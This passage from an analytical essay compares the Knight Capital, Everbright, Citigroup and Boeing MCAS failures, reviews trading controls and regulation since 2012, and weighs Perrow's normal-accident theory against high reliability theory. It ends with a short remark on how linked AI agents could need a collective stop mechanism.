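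The FAA approved the repaired plane after a 20-month review, which is good evidence that the repair addressed the known fault. But the plane's later safety record cannot show how much the limit on repetition contributed, because Boeing changed the training, other software and maintenance procedures at the same time. Only three of the seven safety issues the FAA identified were about MCAS alone, according to a Senate Commerce Committee document.

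### Rules and controls since 2012

US exchanges introduced price bands in April 2013, one of several controls that regulators and exchanges have added since Knight's loss. A stock may not trade too far from its average price over the previous five minutes, and for most large stocks the limit is 5 percent. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. Such bands would have interfered with the sharpest price moves Power Peg caused. They would have had less effect on slow moves, because the band moves with the price. They also don't limit how many shares a broker buys.

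Exchanges also offer kill switches, which cancel a broker's waiting orders and refuse new ones. They can stop a faulty router even if the broker's staff don't know what is wrong with it. But a switch that a person must press works only as quickly as that person decides, and Everbright's orders would all have reached the exchange before anyone pressed the switch.

The SEC's Regulation SCI, adopted in 2014, sets standards for testing and protecting the systems of exchanges, clearing houses and some large trading platforms. It does not cover ordinary brokers, so it would not have applied to Knight's router. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

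European rules that took effect in January 2018 address the fault at Knight much more directly. Firms that trade by algorithm must have a kill switch and limits on the price, value and size of orders. Their systems must also shut off after a strategy has repeated a set number of times, and stay off until an authorized employee turns them back on. This shutoff would have stopped Power Peg even if nobody had understood the fault, as long as the firm had chosen a sensible number and counted the repetitions outside the faulty code.

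Citigroup was already subject to such rules in the UK, which required it to have effective limits and to prevent erroneous orders, but the Prudential Regulation Authority found that it had breached them for more than four years. The two regulators fined it about £62 million, more than it had lost on the trades. Knight was also breaking an existing rule when it lost its money.

The Prudential Regulation Authority repeatedly criticized Citigroup's trading controls during those years, and the bank's own auditors found weaknesses as early as 2018. In 2024 the EU's markets regulator began a joint review with national authorities of the limits that trading firms apply to their orders. Such reviews are most useful if they test whether a limit blocks an oversized order, because Knight's earlier review confirmed that controls existed but failed to identify which ones were missing.

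### Whether losses have fallen

Citigroup lost $48 million and Everbright reported a loss of about $31 million, both far less than Knight's $460 million. Regulators could trace which blocks stopped which of Citigroup's orders, so limits clearly reduced its loss. Everbright's limit was broken, and its loss was small because its trader reacted quickly and the firm sold futures before other investors had the same information. Three cases from three countries are too few to show that limits have generally reduced losses from these accidents.

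A long period without a loss like Knight's would also be weak evidence that controls had improved. If such losses happened at random, once every 14 years on average, and controls never improved, 37 percent of 14-year periods would still have none.

Smaller losses would provide more data, but firms rarely announce them. In May 2018, Citigroup's staff split a large client order that an exchange had rejected, and entered an order to buy two million shares with no price limit and no matching sale. The price jumped at the close and fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million. The loss is public mainly because the regulator described it six years later in a penalty notice about a different mistake. A count based on public reports would miss similar losses at firms that had no later scandal.

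To find out whether losses have fallen, regulators would need reports of all losses above some threshold, along with the number of orders or software releases at each firm. Regulators would also need to count harm to other investors, since a firm can reduce its own loss by passing the cost on. The best available evidence is about how particular limits work, as at Citigroup, not how much the whole industry has improved.

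### Normal accidents and disciplined organizations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), his theory applies to systems that are both complex, so that parts affect each other in ways operators cannot understand, and tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly leads to the next. Perrow called the results "normal accidents" because they come from the nature of the system, and distinguished them from ordinary component failures.

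High reliability theory starts from the observation that some organizations run dangerous systems for long periods without a major accident. These organizations put safety first, train constantly, keep backups and let the people closest to a problem make decisions. Critics of Perrow's theory argue that their record shows accidents are not inevitable.

Trading software is tightly coupled, as Everbright's two-second failure shows. Knight's failure also had some of the complexity Perrow described. An old function, a moved counter and a reused flag combined in a way nobody had foreseen, and staff who misunderstood the problem made it worse.

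Even so, these cases mostly support Perrow's critics. In each, a simple control would have prevented most of the harm, even if its designers had not foreseen the exact fault. Citigroup needed a limit on the whole basket, MCAS needed a limit on repeated activation, and Everbright needed a working limit. Perrow may well be right that complex systems will keep producing surprising faults, but not every such fault has to become a disaster.

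The cases give less reason to expect that organizations will stay disciplined. Citigroup had money, expert staff, repeated warnings and a working block in New York, yet its London desk went nine years without the same block. The FCA also found that the bank had loosened one important control when markets became volatile at the start of the COVID pandemic and had not reviewed it properly since. The change may have been reasonable in 2020, but in 2022 it left the control too weak to stop the mistaken order.

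Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt to reconcile the two theories that accounts for this kind of decline. A good organization can prevent accidents for years, but its success makes people complacent, and daily practice slowly drifts from the written procedures. When an unusual event requires quick coordination, people can no longer manage it. This account explains Knight and Citigroup better than either theory alone. It also means that a limit needs regular tests, because a firm that was careful when it set the limit may not be careful later.

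These cases can't settle the dispute because they are all failures, and high reliability theory is about organizations that avoid failure. Its supporters can also say, after any accident, that the organization had stopped being highly reliable, which makes the theory hard to refute. Perrow's theory has a similar problem, since a system that has run safely for 30 years may not have had its accident yet.

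Perrow's supporters have a stronger point about safeguards. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) uses the theory to argue that each safeguard added after a failure adds complexity and can create new ways for accidents to happen. CrowdStrike's product was itself a safeguard, and it crashed millions of computers. At Citigroup, hundreds of minor warnings hid the important ones. But this is a better argument against complicated safeguards than against simple ones. A cap on the value of a basket can inconvenience traders by blocking a legitimate order, but it can cause few other problems.

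Simple caps would help less in an event like the flash crash, which fits Perrow's theory best. Every firm could have stayed within its own limits while their combined trading drove prices down. Singhal points out that AI agents linked to tools and other models, without independent checks between them, can be both complex and tightly coupled. If companies connect many narrow AI services this way, limiting each one may not be enough, and they will also need a way to stop them all at once, like the exchange's five-second pause.
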